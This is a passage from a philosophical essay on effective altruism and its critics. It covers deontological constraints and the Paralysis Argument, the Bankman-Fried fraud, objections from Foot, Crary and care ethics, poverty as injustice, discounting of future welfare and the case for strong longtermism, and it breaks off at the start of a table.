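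If she counts only the difference she makes, taking the job leads to two more deaths and saves 50 lives. If she counts everything her work helps to cause, she contributes to 30 deaths, and saving the children can't justify that any more than saving the five patients can justify killing the visitor. If she thinks smokers are responsible for their choices, she may conclude that she has killed nobody, although this is harder to believe about people who became addicted at fourteen. All three views are compatible with a strict constraint against doing harm.

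MacAskill relied partly on the first way of counting in a 2014 article on career choice. He argued that taking lucrative but morally controversial work to donate can be better than working for a charity, partly because somebody else would do it anyway. He cited as a precedent Friedrich Engels, who worked in his father's cotton business and used the money to support Karl Marx. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later advised against jobs that do serious direct harm in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

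MacAskill's paper with Mogensen supports that more cautious advice. In one case, a brutal dictatorship offers to buy your weapons, and if you refuse, a less scrupulous competitor will sell it the same ones. MacAskill and Mogensen think you should still refuse, because selling would make you an active party to the murders. They are surely right, so the fact that somebody else would do the job can't be enough to make it permissible. It also matters how serious the harm is and how directly the worker contributes, and an investment banker can point to differences from the arms dealer on both counts. The woman with the tobacco offer has a much weaker case than the banker, and the words "without violating constraints" leave open whether she may accept it.

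### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen use the arms dealer in an argument against the usual understanding of constraints. They begin with a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will one day delay other people. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one new motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. Over the centuries, the trip leads to a great many deaths and prevents about as many.

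To show why this should trouble deontologists, they describe a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll below the average, you save a stranger's life. Otherwise you kill a stranger. You get $1 for rolling. Deontologists would say that you mustn't roll, because a chance of saving someone doesn't make up for a similar chance of killing someone. Suppose the reason not to kill a person is $k$ times as strong as the reason to save one. Treating the two results as equally likely and ignoring the dollar, the value of rolling is

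$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times k$$

This is negative whenever $k$ is greater than 1. A trip to the supermarket is like thousands of rolls. If $k$ is 2 and the trip will cause 1,000 deaths and prevent another 1,000, the balance is $1{,}000 - 2{,}000$, equivalent to 1,000 lives lost, which outweighs the benefit of buying a pint of milk.

Staying at home also affects who lives and who dies. But deontologists generally think that a person who sits still merely allows most of what follows, and that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it. They therefore seem to have a strong reason to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with *sallekhana*, a Jain practice in which a devout person sits motionless and starves to death to avoid harming any living thing. They think the conclusion is absurd and that deontologists must give up at least one of the assumptions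 that lead to it.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the reply that nobody has to consider effects she can't foresee. They argue that people do have to consider improbable harms when the harms are large enough. Even if a button's chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore, you should think again before pressing it if you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. The probability below which we may ignore a harm must therefore depend on how much is at stake, and the remote effects of a drive involve a great many lives.

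Another reply is that the harm passes through a long and tangled series of events, including other people's free choices. The arms dealer example shows that other people's choices don't always excuse us. Another example, which addresses the complexity of the events, involves a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press the button on top and a man in the front row dies, you have killed him, however complicated the machinery was.

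A more promising reply is that nobody has grounds to object when you set out, because the trip is no more likely to harm any particular person than to benefit her. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, also points to acts that raise nobody's prior risk of harm. MacAskill and Mogensen object with a case from Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone would be safer on average, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

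But deontologists can distinguish the ambulance from the supermarket trip. When the ambulance runs someone over, the victim is in plain view and braking would save her. Nobody will ever be able to tell whom the supermarket trip is about to kill, or save that person by stopping. The trip is more like a vaccine that saves thousands and kills a handful unpredictably, and few deontologists think vaccination is wrong. If this distinction is sound, everyday life is permissible and running someone over with the ambulance is still forbidden.

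Deontologists could also narrow the constraint by relying on the doctrine of double effect, which restricts harm that people intend or use as a means more tightly than harm they merely foresee. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits this suggestion to the philosopher David O'Brien. The doctrine is less strict about a drive to the supermarket that leads to a crash in 2190, because the driver doesn't intend the crash. It still condemns the surgeon, who uses the visitor's death as a means. But it has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to run over the walker on the narrow path, since that is only a side effect of rescuing the five. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* suggests that our judgements in such cases probably depend mainly on how vividly we picture the victim, which would be a poor reason for counting some harms more than others.

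MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic is trying to improve the very long-term future, and the good she can expect to do may be large enough to outweigh all the random harm. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If her work also caused a million deaths at random and prevented a million, a deontologist with a $k$ of 2 would deduct only one million lives from that total. But this defence covers only acts meant to improve the very long-term future. A deontologist who accepted it could keep her constraints but would lose nearly all her permissions, including the one to buy a cello.

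Even that escape depends on how much the good must outweigh the harm. A forum post, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, expresses the deontologist's position as a ratio. She may not kill one person to save three, but she may kill one to save billions. If the required ratio is high, an ordinary job in pandemic prevention might not meet it once she counted all the job's remote effects. The job would also fall short if Bostrom's 100 million lives mostly belong to people who will exist only if we act, and creating them does not count as a benefit.

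The Paralysis Argument is most damaging to deontologists who give extra weight to every harm, however remote, and then add up the results. This combination is odd because it applies a consequentialist method of dealing with risk to duties that people owe one another. MacAskill and Mogensen take the method from the philosopher Seth Lazar, and they are right that deontologists need some account of risk. But deontologists seem able to do without this method if they judge an act by whether it is fair to each person beforehand and whether anyone could later avoid the harm.

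### The Bankman-Fried fraud

In 2012, MacAskill told Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. Bankman-Fried went into finance, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and became one of the movement's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a jury found that he had defrauded customers and investors, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, puts the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

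Sam Bankman-Fried denied fraud at his trial but admitted failures of risk management and said an $8 billion balance had surprised him, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct (Part 2)*. The appeals court upheld his conviction on 12 June 2026. It found that he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political donations and investments while telling them it was safe. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* lists his arguments.

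In a podcast in March 2022, months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried a hypothetical game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the new Earth was truly separate, and didn't back down when Cowen asked about playing repeatedly. After ten double-or-nothing rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840.

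Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and testified against him, gave the most direct evidence about his ethics. She said he described himself as a utilitarian, thought utilitarian defences of rules against lying and stealing didn't work, and believed the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. His own remarks are harder to reconcile with her account. Shortly after FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he said a lot of it was, though not all.

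MacAskill wrote within days that he was outraged if Bankman-Fried had deceived people and misused their money. He pointed out that effective altruists had long stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral constraints, and quoted passages from his own books against doing harm for the greater good. In 2024 he added that the fraud didn't look to him like the result of a careful expected-value calculation. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, was more critical of the movement, which he thought had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient way to rationalise it.

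A careful utilitarian would also have condemned the fraud. Exchanges that secretly lend out customers' deposits often collapse, and anyone could have foreseen that a collapse would hurt thousands of people and discredit the causes he supported. But on this reasoning, whether the fraud was wrong depends on how likely a collapse was. At $4,000 a life, $8 billion could save two million children, if we ignore the rise in price as the best opportunities run out. If he had been nearly certain of getting away with it and had spent every dollar on malaria, a strict maximiser would have struggled to explain why he shouldn't do it.

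A deontologist can judge Sam Bankman-Fried's use of FTX customers' money without knowing the odds that his bets would succeed. The customers resemble the lender in Kant's example of the false promise, since they would not have handed over their money if they had known what he was doing with it. Whether they later got it back does not affect that judgement. Law360 reports in *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* that his claim he could have repaid everyone made no difference to his appeal. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and bets it successfully.

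The case is therefore evidence against the strong form of maximisation, at least as a guide for people who control other people's money. It is much weaker evidence against effective altruism as MacAskill and Pummer define it, since fraud breaks the clause in their definition however the proceeds are spent. It is not evidence against the weaker idea that more good is better than less. Even the conclusion about the strong form is tentative, because nobody knows how far his beliefs about ethics caused what he did, and many people with no interest in philosophy have stolen from customers.

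Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, warned about maximisation in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), two months before FTX collapsed. Maximising one thing means being ready to sacrifice everything else for it, which he thought was a terrible idea unless one was very sure of having picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they disagree about what it is and can't measure it reliably. He thought the movement worked partly because most members avoided this danger by being moderate and caring about many things besides the official goal.

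Karnofsky's warning gives someone who is unsure what is good a reason to keep promises, even if she suspects that utilitarianism is true. But it isn't quite a constraint, because her reason would weaken as she became more confident, and confident people most need constraining.

### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

If caring equally about everyone made people more willing to harm one person for the sake of others, effective altruists would have a problem that they couldn't fix by adding a clause to a definition. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues (2018) designed a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that measures the two attitudes separately. Five of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence. One is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing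 an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

Among nearly a thousand American adults, scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were only weakly correlated. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathy, identify more with humanity as a whole and be more religious. Those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to have less empathy and more of the traits associated with psychopathy. But the two scores were closely related in a smaller sample of moral philosophers. A philosopher who accepts one half of utilitarianism may feel that consistency requires accepting the other, whereas most people have no theory that connects them.

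The effective altruists whom Law and colleagues studied scored high on both attitudes, so effective altruists in general may be more like the philosophers. The organ donors scored high only on impartial beneficence, which shows that people can have that attitude without being willing to harm. A high score for instrumental harm is weak evidence about how someone would run a company. The statements describe emergencies in which the harm is certain to work, and a person can agree that torture would be justified to stop a bomb without thinking that she may spend her customers' deposits.

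## Objections from justice, virtue and care

Most deontologists who forbid a surgeon to kill one visitor to save five patients still agree that five survivors would be a better outcome than one. Philippa Foot thought this conceded too much. Once people accept that one outcome is best overall, forbidding anyone to bring it about looks irrational, and she noticed that even philosophers who were sure utilitarianism was false kept being troubled by it. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), she asked whether "the best state of affairs" means anything as utilitarians use it.

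### Foot on good outcomes

Leopards' speed is good for leopards and bad for gazelles, but it's hard to know what it would mean to call it simply a good state of affairs, good for nobody in particular. Utilitarians can answer that they mean good "from a moral point of view". But they and their opponents disagree about what that point of view is, so Foot thought this answer assumed what they needed to prove. In an interview published as *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), she said that virtues and vices made sense to her, but that she couldn't get her "feet on the ground" with the idea of the best state of affairs.

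Foot did find one ordinary use for the phrase "a better outcome". When a flood kills fewer people than everyone feared, a kind person is glad and calls it a good thing. The phrase gets its meaning here from the kind person's wish for others to do well. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what it may aim at. A man who owes his neighbour £500 doesn't have to ask whether the world would be better if he sent the money to a clinic. Likewise, a benevolent person wants fewer deaths but doesn't want the surgeon to kill her visitor to bring that about. Foot holds that nobody can rank the surgeon's two outcomes from a standpoint outside all the virtues, so a surgeon who spares the visitor isn't turning down a better outcome.

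If Foot is right, utilitarianism loses much of its appeal, but effective altruism survives fairly well. In *Effective Justice*, Crisp and Pummer (2020) point out that sceptics like Foot can accept "doing good" in the sense of benefiting others. A malaria net is good for the child who sleeps under it, and a benevolent donor can ask which of two charities would benefit people more. Foot's account of benevolence also gives the donor a reason to ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she thought that someone who never learns basic first aid lacks charity, however good her intentions, because the knowledge is useful and easy to get. A donor who never checks whether a charity works seems to have the same fault. According to *Philippa Ruth Foot*, she had a lifelong connection with Oxfam and gave its 1992 memorial lecture, on charity and justice.

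Her argument rules out treating MacAskill's ranking of outcomes as a standard for judging all conduct, but I think it goes slightly too far, because a just person also seems to compare outcomes. If the number of murders in a city halves, a just person may be glad that fewer people died and also that fewer people wronged someone.

### Crary on the detached observer

Alice Crary draws on Foot to reach a more hostile conclusion. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary 2021) presents three critiques. One, the institutional critique, is that effective altruists prefer actions with measurable short-term effects and neglect the social structures that cause suffering. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (Oxford Public Philosophy), she calls it the best known of the three but the least threatening, since effective altruists can accept it and try to count more kinds of effects. The legal philosopher Brian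 Leiter disagrees and calls it the "really decisive one" (*Against Effective Altruism*, Leiter Reports blog, 2021).

Crary's philosophical critique is that much of what matters is invisible from the point of view of the universe, which effective altruists, following Sidgwick, try to take. An inspector who records hospice patients' pain and the time nurses spend with them may miss that one nurse's jokes humiliate an old man, because noticing this takes some feeling for his dignity. The humiliation is still a fact, and Crary thinks values are generally like this, objective but visible only to people with the right sensitivities. She holds that acting rightly means responding justly to one's circumstances, sometimes by promoting welfare and sometimes by giving people what one owes them. In the second case, she denies that the result is morally worse for containing less welfare, so on her view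 there is no single quantity of good to maximise.

Crary's composite critique applies this to institutions. If people can understand an unjust society only by sharing the perspective of those it harms, better measurement won't help effective altruists judge campaigns to change it. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators' ratings for 2019. Of the eight highly rated farmed-animal charities, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and two concentrated on structural change. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term effects. She worries that such ratings draw money away from groups whose results are harder to count, such as vegan organisations that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States.

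An effective altruist can accept much of what Crary says about perception. The inspector should listen to people who know the old man, but once she learns that he is humiliated, she still has to decide whether to spend her budget on training nurses or on pain relief. Some of Crary's objections also concern cause and effect. Crary grants that better conditions can reduce animals' pain and might hasten the end of factory farming, but she thinks they might instead help it survive. Evidence about past reforms bears on that question, whatever one's theory of value. Her critique is stronger when activists are trying to change what a society regards as cruel or unjust, since there may be no outcome that both sides would accept as a measure of success.

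Crary later attacked longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) and in a Dublin lecture in October 2025, which the Royal Institute of Philosophy published in January 2026 as "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI". In the talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (April 2026), Crary argues that projections of enormous future welfare make present harms look trivial, including biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use. Crary also traces longtermist ideas to transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, and traces the funding of institutes that develop these ideas to technology billionaires.

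The history is a reason to examine the arguments closely, but it can't show that they are false. "Cover" is also an odd description of the movement, since AI companies' allies in Washington accused it in September 2026 of holding the industry back. Crary herself mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wants to halt AI research. Her moral point is better. If justice limits benevolence, a company can't excuse cheating its workers by pointing to the welfare of people in the distant future.

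### Care and mutual aid

Care ethicists also think that people learn what matters up close, but they emphasise relationships more than perception. A father finds out what his frightened daughter needs by trying things and watching how she responds. Someone who knew only statistics about frightened children would do worse. In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings argued that caring is complete only when the other person receives it as care. She concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete the relationship without abandoning people closer to her.

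Noddings later softened this view. It is hard to accept because a child with malaria needs the same medicine whether or not the person paying for it knows her, even though relationships may be the best way to learn what someone needs.

*Solidarity Over Charity* defends a less severe position. In a mutual aid network, neighbours both give and receive food, money and help, as many did during Covid, whereas help from a charity goes one way. The paper calls solidarity, community-building and care "relationship goods" and argues that they have value beyond their results. If a friend valued your care only for what he got out of it, you would think him a poor friend. In the paper's view, an effective altruist who values solidarity only as a means to reform makes the same mistake.

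Someone who values solidarity for its own sake still has to decide how much time and money to give it. The paper accepts that many effective altruists could also take part in mutual aid, and directs its argument at utilitarians who think doing the most good is obligatory. It has a point against them, since relationships are hard to sustain if one is ready to leave whenever a better use of one's time appears. But networks of neighbours mostly share what the neighbourhood already has, so a rich district can build strong relationships this way without sending any money to Borno.

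The best-known example of this conflict involves Peter Singer, who helped to pay for his mother's care when she developed Alzheimer's disease. He told an interviewer in 1999 that this was "probably not the best use" of his money. Carol Adams, who with Crary and Lori Gruen edited a 2023 collection of attacks on effective altruism, thinks that he was right to pay and that his own theory kept him from seeing why. Richard Pettigrew answers her in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*. He says that a British nursing home costs £800 a week on average, or about £200,000 over five years, and that effective altruists would expect that sum to prevent the deaths of fifty children. He thinks Singer may have been permitted to pay, but that the comparison should make anyone hesitate. In Pettigrew's experience, effective altruists care no less than other people about those they love, and they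 feel about strangers' suffering roughly as most people feel about a relative's. He calls this taking "the view from everywhere" instead of the view from nowhere.

That is a generous description of people who reported less concern for friends and family than the public did in the survey by Law and colleagues. But Pettigrew is right that sympathy alone doesn't tell a person what to do when she can't help everyone she sympathises with.

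Pettigrew agrees with the critics that effective altruists should listen more to the people they want to help. Two contributors to the collection describe vegan campaigns that failed in poor communities in the United States and Brazil because they promoted meat substitutes that were too expensive and sold too far away. Local people could have predicted this. But Pettigrew doubts that local knowledge makes other evidence unnecessary, because the causes of social problems are often unclear even to the people who suffer from them.

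Evaluators can also ask people what they want, as they did when they surveyed poor households in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell's moral weights. Bernard Williams thought utilitarians showed too little respect for ordinary people's efforts to make sense of their own lives, and Jubb, in *Effective Altruism and Political Theory’s Audience*, develops this into a charge of arrogance. The survey only partly answers that charge, because other people still decided how to use the households' responses.

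### Poverty as an injustice

If poverty is an injustice, rich people who send money abroad may be paying a debt rather than doing a kindness. Kant raised this possibility in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he observed that people can usually afford to be generous because unjust governments have favoured them. He doubted that a rich man's help then deserved to be called beneficence. Thomas Pogge developed a modern version in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), arguing that rich countries harm the poor by imposing unfair international rules. For example, these rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and leaves later citizens with the debts.

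Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) helps to explain why the difference matters. Darwall imagines someone standing on your toes. You might get him to move by making him feel sorry that there is pain in the world, which would give him the same sort of reason as any bystander who could end it. Or you might demand that he get off, because they are your toes and he has no right to stand there. The demand gives him a reason that depends on your authority to hold him accountable. If he moves only out of pity, he hasn't acknowledged that you could insist on it.

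On this view, a donor who treats the poor only as opportunities to do good overlooks their just claim to the money, even if she sends them the right amount. People with a just claim can demand an explanation, an apology or a change in the rules, while people who receive a gift are expected to be grateful. A debt is also owed to particular people, so a mining company that has poisoned a village's water must compensate that village, even if the same money would save more lives somewhere else.

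The reply is that injustice causes only part of poor people's need. Malaria killed children long before there were international trade rules, and a child whose illness is nobody's fault still needs medicine. Even where injustice caused the need, an ordinary citizen usually can't trace her share of the debt to particular people. If she owes something to hundreds of millions of people and can pay only a few, she needs a way to choose, and how much each would gain is an obvious consideration.

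Chappell suggests that people could first meet their special obligations of justice, provided these are limited, and then follow effective altruism in whatever further good they do. But he also says it would be indecent, perhaps even unjust, for Americans to neglect the far worse plight of the global poor because of such obligations at home. That seems right about a vague duty to improve one's own society, but wrong about the mining company.

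### Reforming institutions

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made the institutional critique famous in a 2015 essay for the *London Review of Books*. She complained that effective altruists had little to say about the deeper sources of misery, such as debt, war, exploitation and the rules of international trade, and mostly left existing institutions as they were. She also asked how anyone would calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. One would have to estimate the probability and value of a society unlike any that has existed, whose members might be very different from us.

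Iason Gabriel and Brian McElwee made a more moderate objection in a 2019 essay on systemic change. They argued that effective altruists favour programmes that are almost certain to do a moderate amount of good, such as distributing malaria nets, and attempts to prevent human extinction, which would do an enormous amount of good if they worked but will probably make no difference. In their view, effective altruists neglect political reforms whose value and chance of success lie between these extremes. In an invented example, $1 million spent on malaria medicine saves 250 children. The same sum might pay for a campaign to ban lead in cookware, with a 1-in-20 chance of saving 10,000 lives. The campaign would probably achieve nothing, but on average it would save 500 people, twice as many as the medicine.

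Effective altruists can accept this objection without changing their principles, since it says they have overlooked a way to do more good. Some have acted on it. Open Philanthropy funded criminal justice reform in the United States for years, but moved the programme to a separate organisation in 2021, partly because it thought GiveWell's charities could do more good with the money. Someone who disagrees with that decision can use the same method, but needs a better estimate of how much good each option does.

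Leiter thinks the method itself is at fault. He argues that Singer's followers would do far more good if they all put their money and effort into radical political change than they do by donating. They decline, he says, because each person's contribution would be negligible, and this reasoning guarantees that the system survives.

In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) replies with a version of Singer's pond. Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the town has decided to fence it off. You can help build the fence, or you can work as a lifeguard and save several children. The fence will have either more than enough builders without you or too few even with you. Freiman thinks you should spend all your volunteering hours as a lifeguard, although the fence would remove the cause of the drownings. It would be bad if everyone reasoned this way, but it would also be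 bad if everyone became a neurosurgeon and nobody farmed, and that is no objection to becoming one. He quotes Berkey, who argues that working for a revolution with hardly any committed revolutionaries is a poor use of anyone's time, however good its success would be.

Freiman is right about the lake, but only because he stipulates that your work on the fence makes no difference. People deciding whether to join a campaign seldom know that their help will make no difference. Suppose the fence would eventually save 5,000 children, and your help raises the chance of finishing it by one in a thousand. Your work then saves five children on average, more than a lifeguard who rescues three. As Pettigrew points out, effective altruists already use this reasoning to support work that lowers the risk of extinction very slightly, so they can't dismiss revolutionaries merely because success is improbable.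 They can still object that revolutions often go badly wrong.

Freiman accepts that an individual should pursue reform when it would do the most good. He also sets aside reasons for political action unrelated to benefiting people, such as avoiding complicity in an unjust system. His argument is therefore a better reply to Leiter than to someone who agrees with Darwall.

### Chappell's dilemma

Chappell poses a dilemma for critics who say that effective altruism can't recognise the need for systemic change. If their total evidence supports the idea that working for such change is a better bet than safer alternatives, effective altruism recommends it. If it doesn't, the critics have no basis for thinking it the better option.

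Chappell counts far more than randomised trials as evidence. Someone who believes that civil rights activism greatly improved American society can use that history to estimate what similar activism might achieve today. The estimate will be rough, but effective altruists already make rough estimates of the value of humanity's whole future. Chappell asks why the harms of racism should be impossible to estimate if the harms of extinction aren't.

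The dilemma works well against Leiter, who claims that radical politics would do more good even by utilitarian standards, but less well against someone who denies that the options can be compared on a single scale. Suppose a donor can either save fifty lives with malaria medicine or pay for a commission where 10,000 victims of a fallen dictatorship can testify and learn what happened to their relatives. She may think that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would make it better, so she should prefer the medicine if it would save fifty-one lives. If she still thinks that neither is better, the two may be incomparable. The philosopher Joseph Raz described this insensitivity to small improvements as a mark of incomparability.

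In that case, the evidence can't show that the commission is a better bet, because "better" doesn't apply. But the donor can still have a good reason to fund it, because the victims have a claim to the truth. The second half of Chappell's dilemma depends on the assumption that anyone who prefers an option must think it does better on a common scale. The donor can reject that assumption, as can the man who owes his neighbour £500, since he repays the money without comparing anything.

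Chappell partly recognises this. He says that if critics merely find that no credible estimate ranks structural injustice above malaria as a priority, their real disagreement is with the cause-neutral commitment to doing more good. That is true of some critics, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement with effective altruism.

If the options can't be compared, the donor also can't tell other people that they ought to have chosen the commission, and most critics of effective altruism want to say something like that. It is implausible, too, that the options would remain incomparable however many lives the medicine would save. If it would save 50,000, nearly everyone would choose it, including most people who care deeply about truth and reconciliation. Incomparability therefore helps to justify a choice when the stakes are roughly balanced, but much less so when the donor passes up a hundred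 times as much good.

### Effective justice

Even a donor who puts justice ahead of welfare may have to choose between injustices. Crisp and Pummer propose a movement for such people, which they call Effective Justice. Its members would hold that everyone has some reason to promote justice for all people, and more reason to promote more of it, other things being equal. Crisp and Pummer support this with four kinds of choice, in each of which the overall benefits are the same or otherwise irrelevant:

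- Your own acts: you can break moderately serious promises to two people or very serious promises to ten.
- Other people's acts: you can prevent someone from committing a few small injustices or many large ones.
- Institutions: you can stop a country from worsening discrimination in the promotion of top executives, or stop it from denying women any legal right to free speech.
- Distributions: you can give equal benefits to a billion of the world's worst-off people, or to a billion people many of whom are much better off.

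In each case, one option seems more just than the other. The second kind of case is the most disputed. Scanlon and McMahan, among others, have doubted that we have a reason to prevent other people's wrongdoing beyond our reason to prevent its bad effects. The fourth kind may show only that people should give priority to the worst off, which some philosophers don't regard as a matter of justice.

A more basic objection is that justice calls for respect, not promotion. If I owe you respect, I can't make up for insulting you by getting two other people to respect each other. Crisp and Pummer accept that justice may sometimes work like this, and that a duty not to steal purses can be stricter than any duty to stop others from stealing them. They claim only that people can sometimes promote justice. Their opponent could insist, as some Stoics did, that all injustices are equally wrong, but then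 she would have no reason to protect women's free speech before executives' job promotions.

This seems a strong argument against activists who object to ranking causes at all. Suppose a foundation wants to help innocent people in prison. It can pay lawyers to free 20 of them, or pay for a change to the bail laws that would keep 500 innocent people out of jail for just as long. Calling the work justice instead of charity gives the foundation no reason to prefer the 20. It would need estimates, which would be harder to make than estimates of disability-adjusted life years because there is no agreed unit of injustice. Someone would have to decide how many months of wrongful imprisonment are as unjust as losing the right to vote.

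The same reasoning doesn't apply to the man with the £500 debt. If he spent the money on a campaign that persuaded ten other debtors to pay, there would be fewer unpaid debts, but his neighbour could still demand the £500.

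## People who do not yet exist

People who will be born in 2226 can't yet demand anything from us the way a creditor can, but their welfare may matter just as much as ours. Sidgwick thought a person's good matters equally whoever they are and whenever they live. In an example of Parfit's, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a child treads on it a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would have the next day, so it's hard to see how the delay could excuse leaving the glass there. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, takes as a premise that an event's moral importance doesn't depend on when it happens.

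### Discounting the future

Economists who compare present costs with future benefits usually count the future benefits for less. Most of them use a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $r$ is the yearly rate at which they discount future consumption, $g$ is how fast consumption grows, and $\eta$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If people in 2100 are five times as rich as we are, another £100 will do less for each of them than for each of us, and $\eta g$ accounts for this. An impartial person can accept this part of the formula. The other term, $\delta$, is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts welfare itself merely because it comes later.

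At a pure discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a death in 200 years counts for $1/1.03^{200}$, or about 1/369, of a death today. Saving one person now would therefore justify letting 368 people die in 2226. By the same reasoning, someone alive in 1687 could have considered one neighbour's death worse than the deaths of 20,000 people living today.

In their work on climate change, the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about how fast countries should cut emissions, largely because they used different discount rates. Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent. Stern used 0.1 per cent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus traced Stern's near-zero rate to British utilitarianism, but Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference.

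Some economists defend discounting because, without it, the present generation seems to have to sacrifice too much. Kenneth Arrow calculated that it might have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable. Parfit replied that anyone who thinks this sacrifice is too large should limit it. A limit would keep the present generation from having to save too much, whereas a discount rate would also give little weight to the harm that broken glass or nuclear waste left today could do to people in 2226.

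### Partiality towards our own generation

Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, thinks philosophers have been too quick to dismiss pure time preference on the grounds that a person's date of birth makes her neither more deserving nor more needy. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that she has a higher moral status, and we could have similar agent-relative reasons to favour nearer generations over later ones. The next generation includes our children, and the one after that our grandchildren. Most people think they may favour close relatives over distant ones, so our special concern can weaken with each generation. Stern, who opposed pure discounting, thought this was the only ethical argument for it that had "some traction".

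One of Parfit's two objections was that special relationships make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that many people who would turn a runaway trolley away from five strangers and onto one would refuse if that one person were their own child.

Parfit also pointed out that kinship can't justify discounting at a constant rate. Our special concern for a descendant adds to the concern we owe any stranger, so even if it shrinks to nothing, she still counts for as much as a stranger does. Mogensen accepts this. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 descendants living in 500 years. Anyone who defended that rate on grounds of kinship would also have to value one of us above 1,710 strangers alive today, which he considers excessive "clan loyalty". He suggests that no future person should count for less than about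 a 500th of one of us.

Kinship also seems irrelevant to a Londoner who must choose between helping Bangladeshis now and cutting emissions to protect Bangladeshis in 2150, since she is related to neither group. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for humanity as a whole. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Together they have most reason to rescue their two children, although neither has any reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. Everyone now alive may similarly share a reason to favour the next generation.

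Mogensen's argument is plausible for a climate treaty but not for the cellist, who isn't acting for humanity when she gives away $4,000. A child in Borno and a child born in 2300 are both strangers to her. Even where the argument applies, it won't keep the interests of far-future people from outweighing those of people alive today. If 100 trillion future people each count for 1/500 as much as a person alive today, together they count for as much as 200 billion present people, or 24 times the current population.

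### The case for strong longtermism

Longtermists think that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists think the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of our choices today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest argument for the strong view in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face, such as how to spend charitable money, the best options are also the best for the far future, roughly everything after the next century. The newest version is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). The detailed figures date from 2021, but Curran (2025) reports in *Longtermism and aggregation* that the chapter's most conservative estimate is still 100 trillion future people.

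The argument has three steps:

1. The future will, on average across the possibilities, contain an enormous number of people.
2. Some things we can do now would have effects that last.
3. Per dollar, the best of these can therefore be expected to do far more good than the best ways of helping people soon.

For the first step, Greaves and MacAskill use rough estimates of how long civilisation might last and how many people it could support. They count digital minds as people if the minds are conscious and have a similar moral status.

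| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
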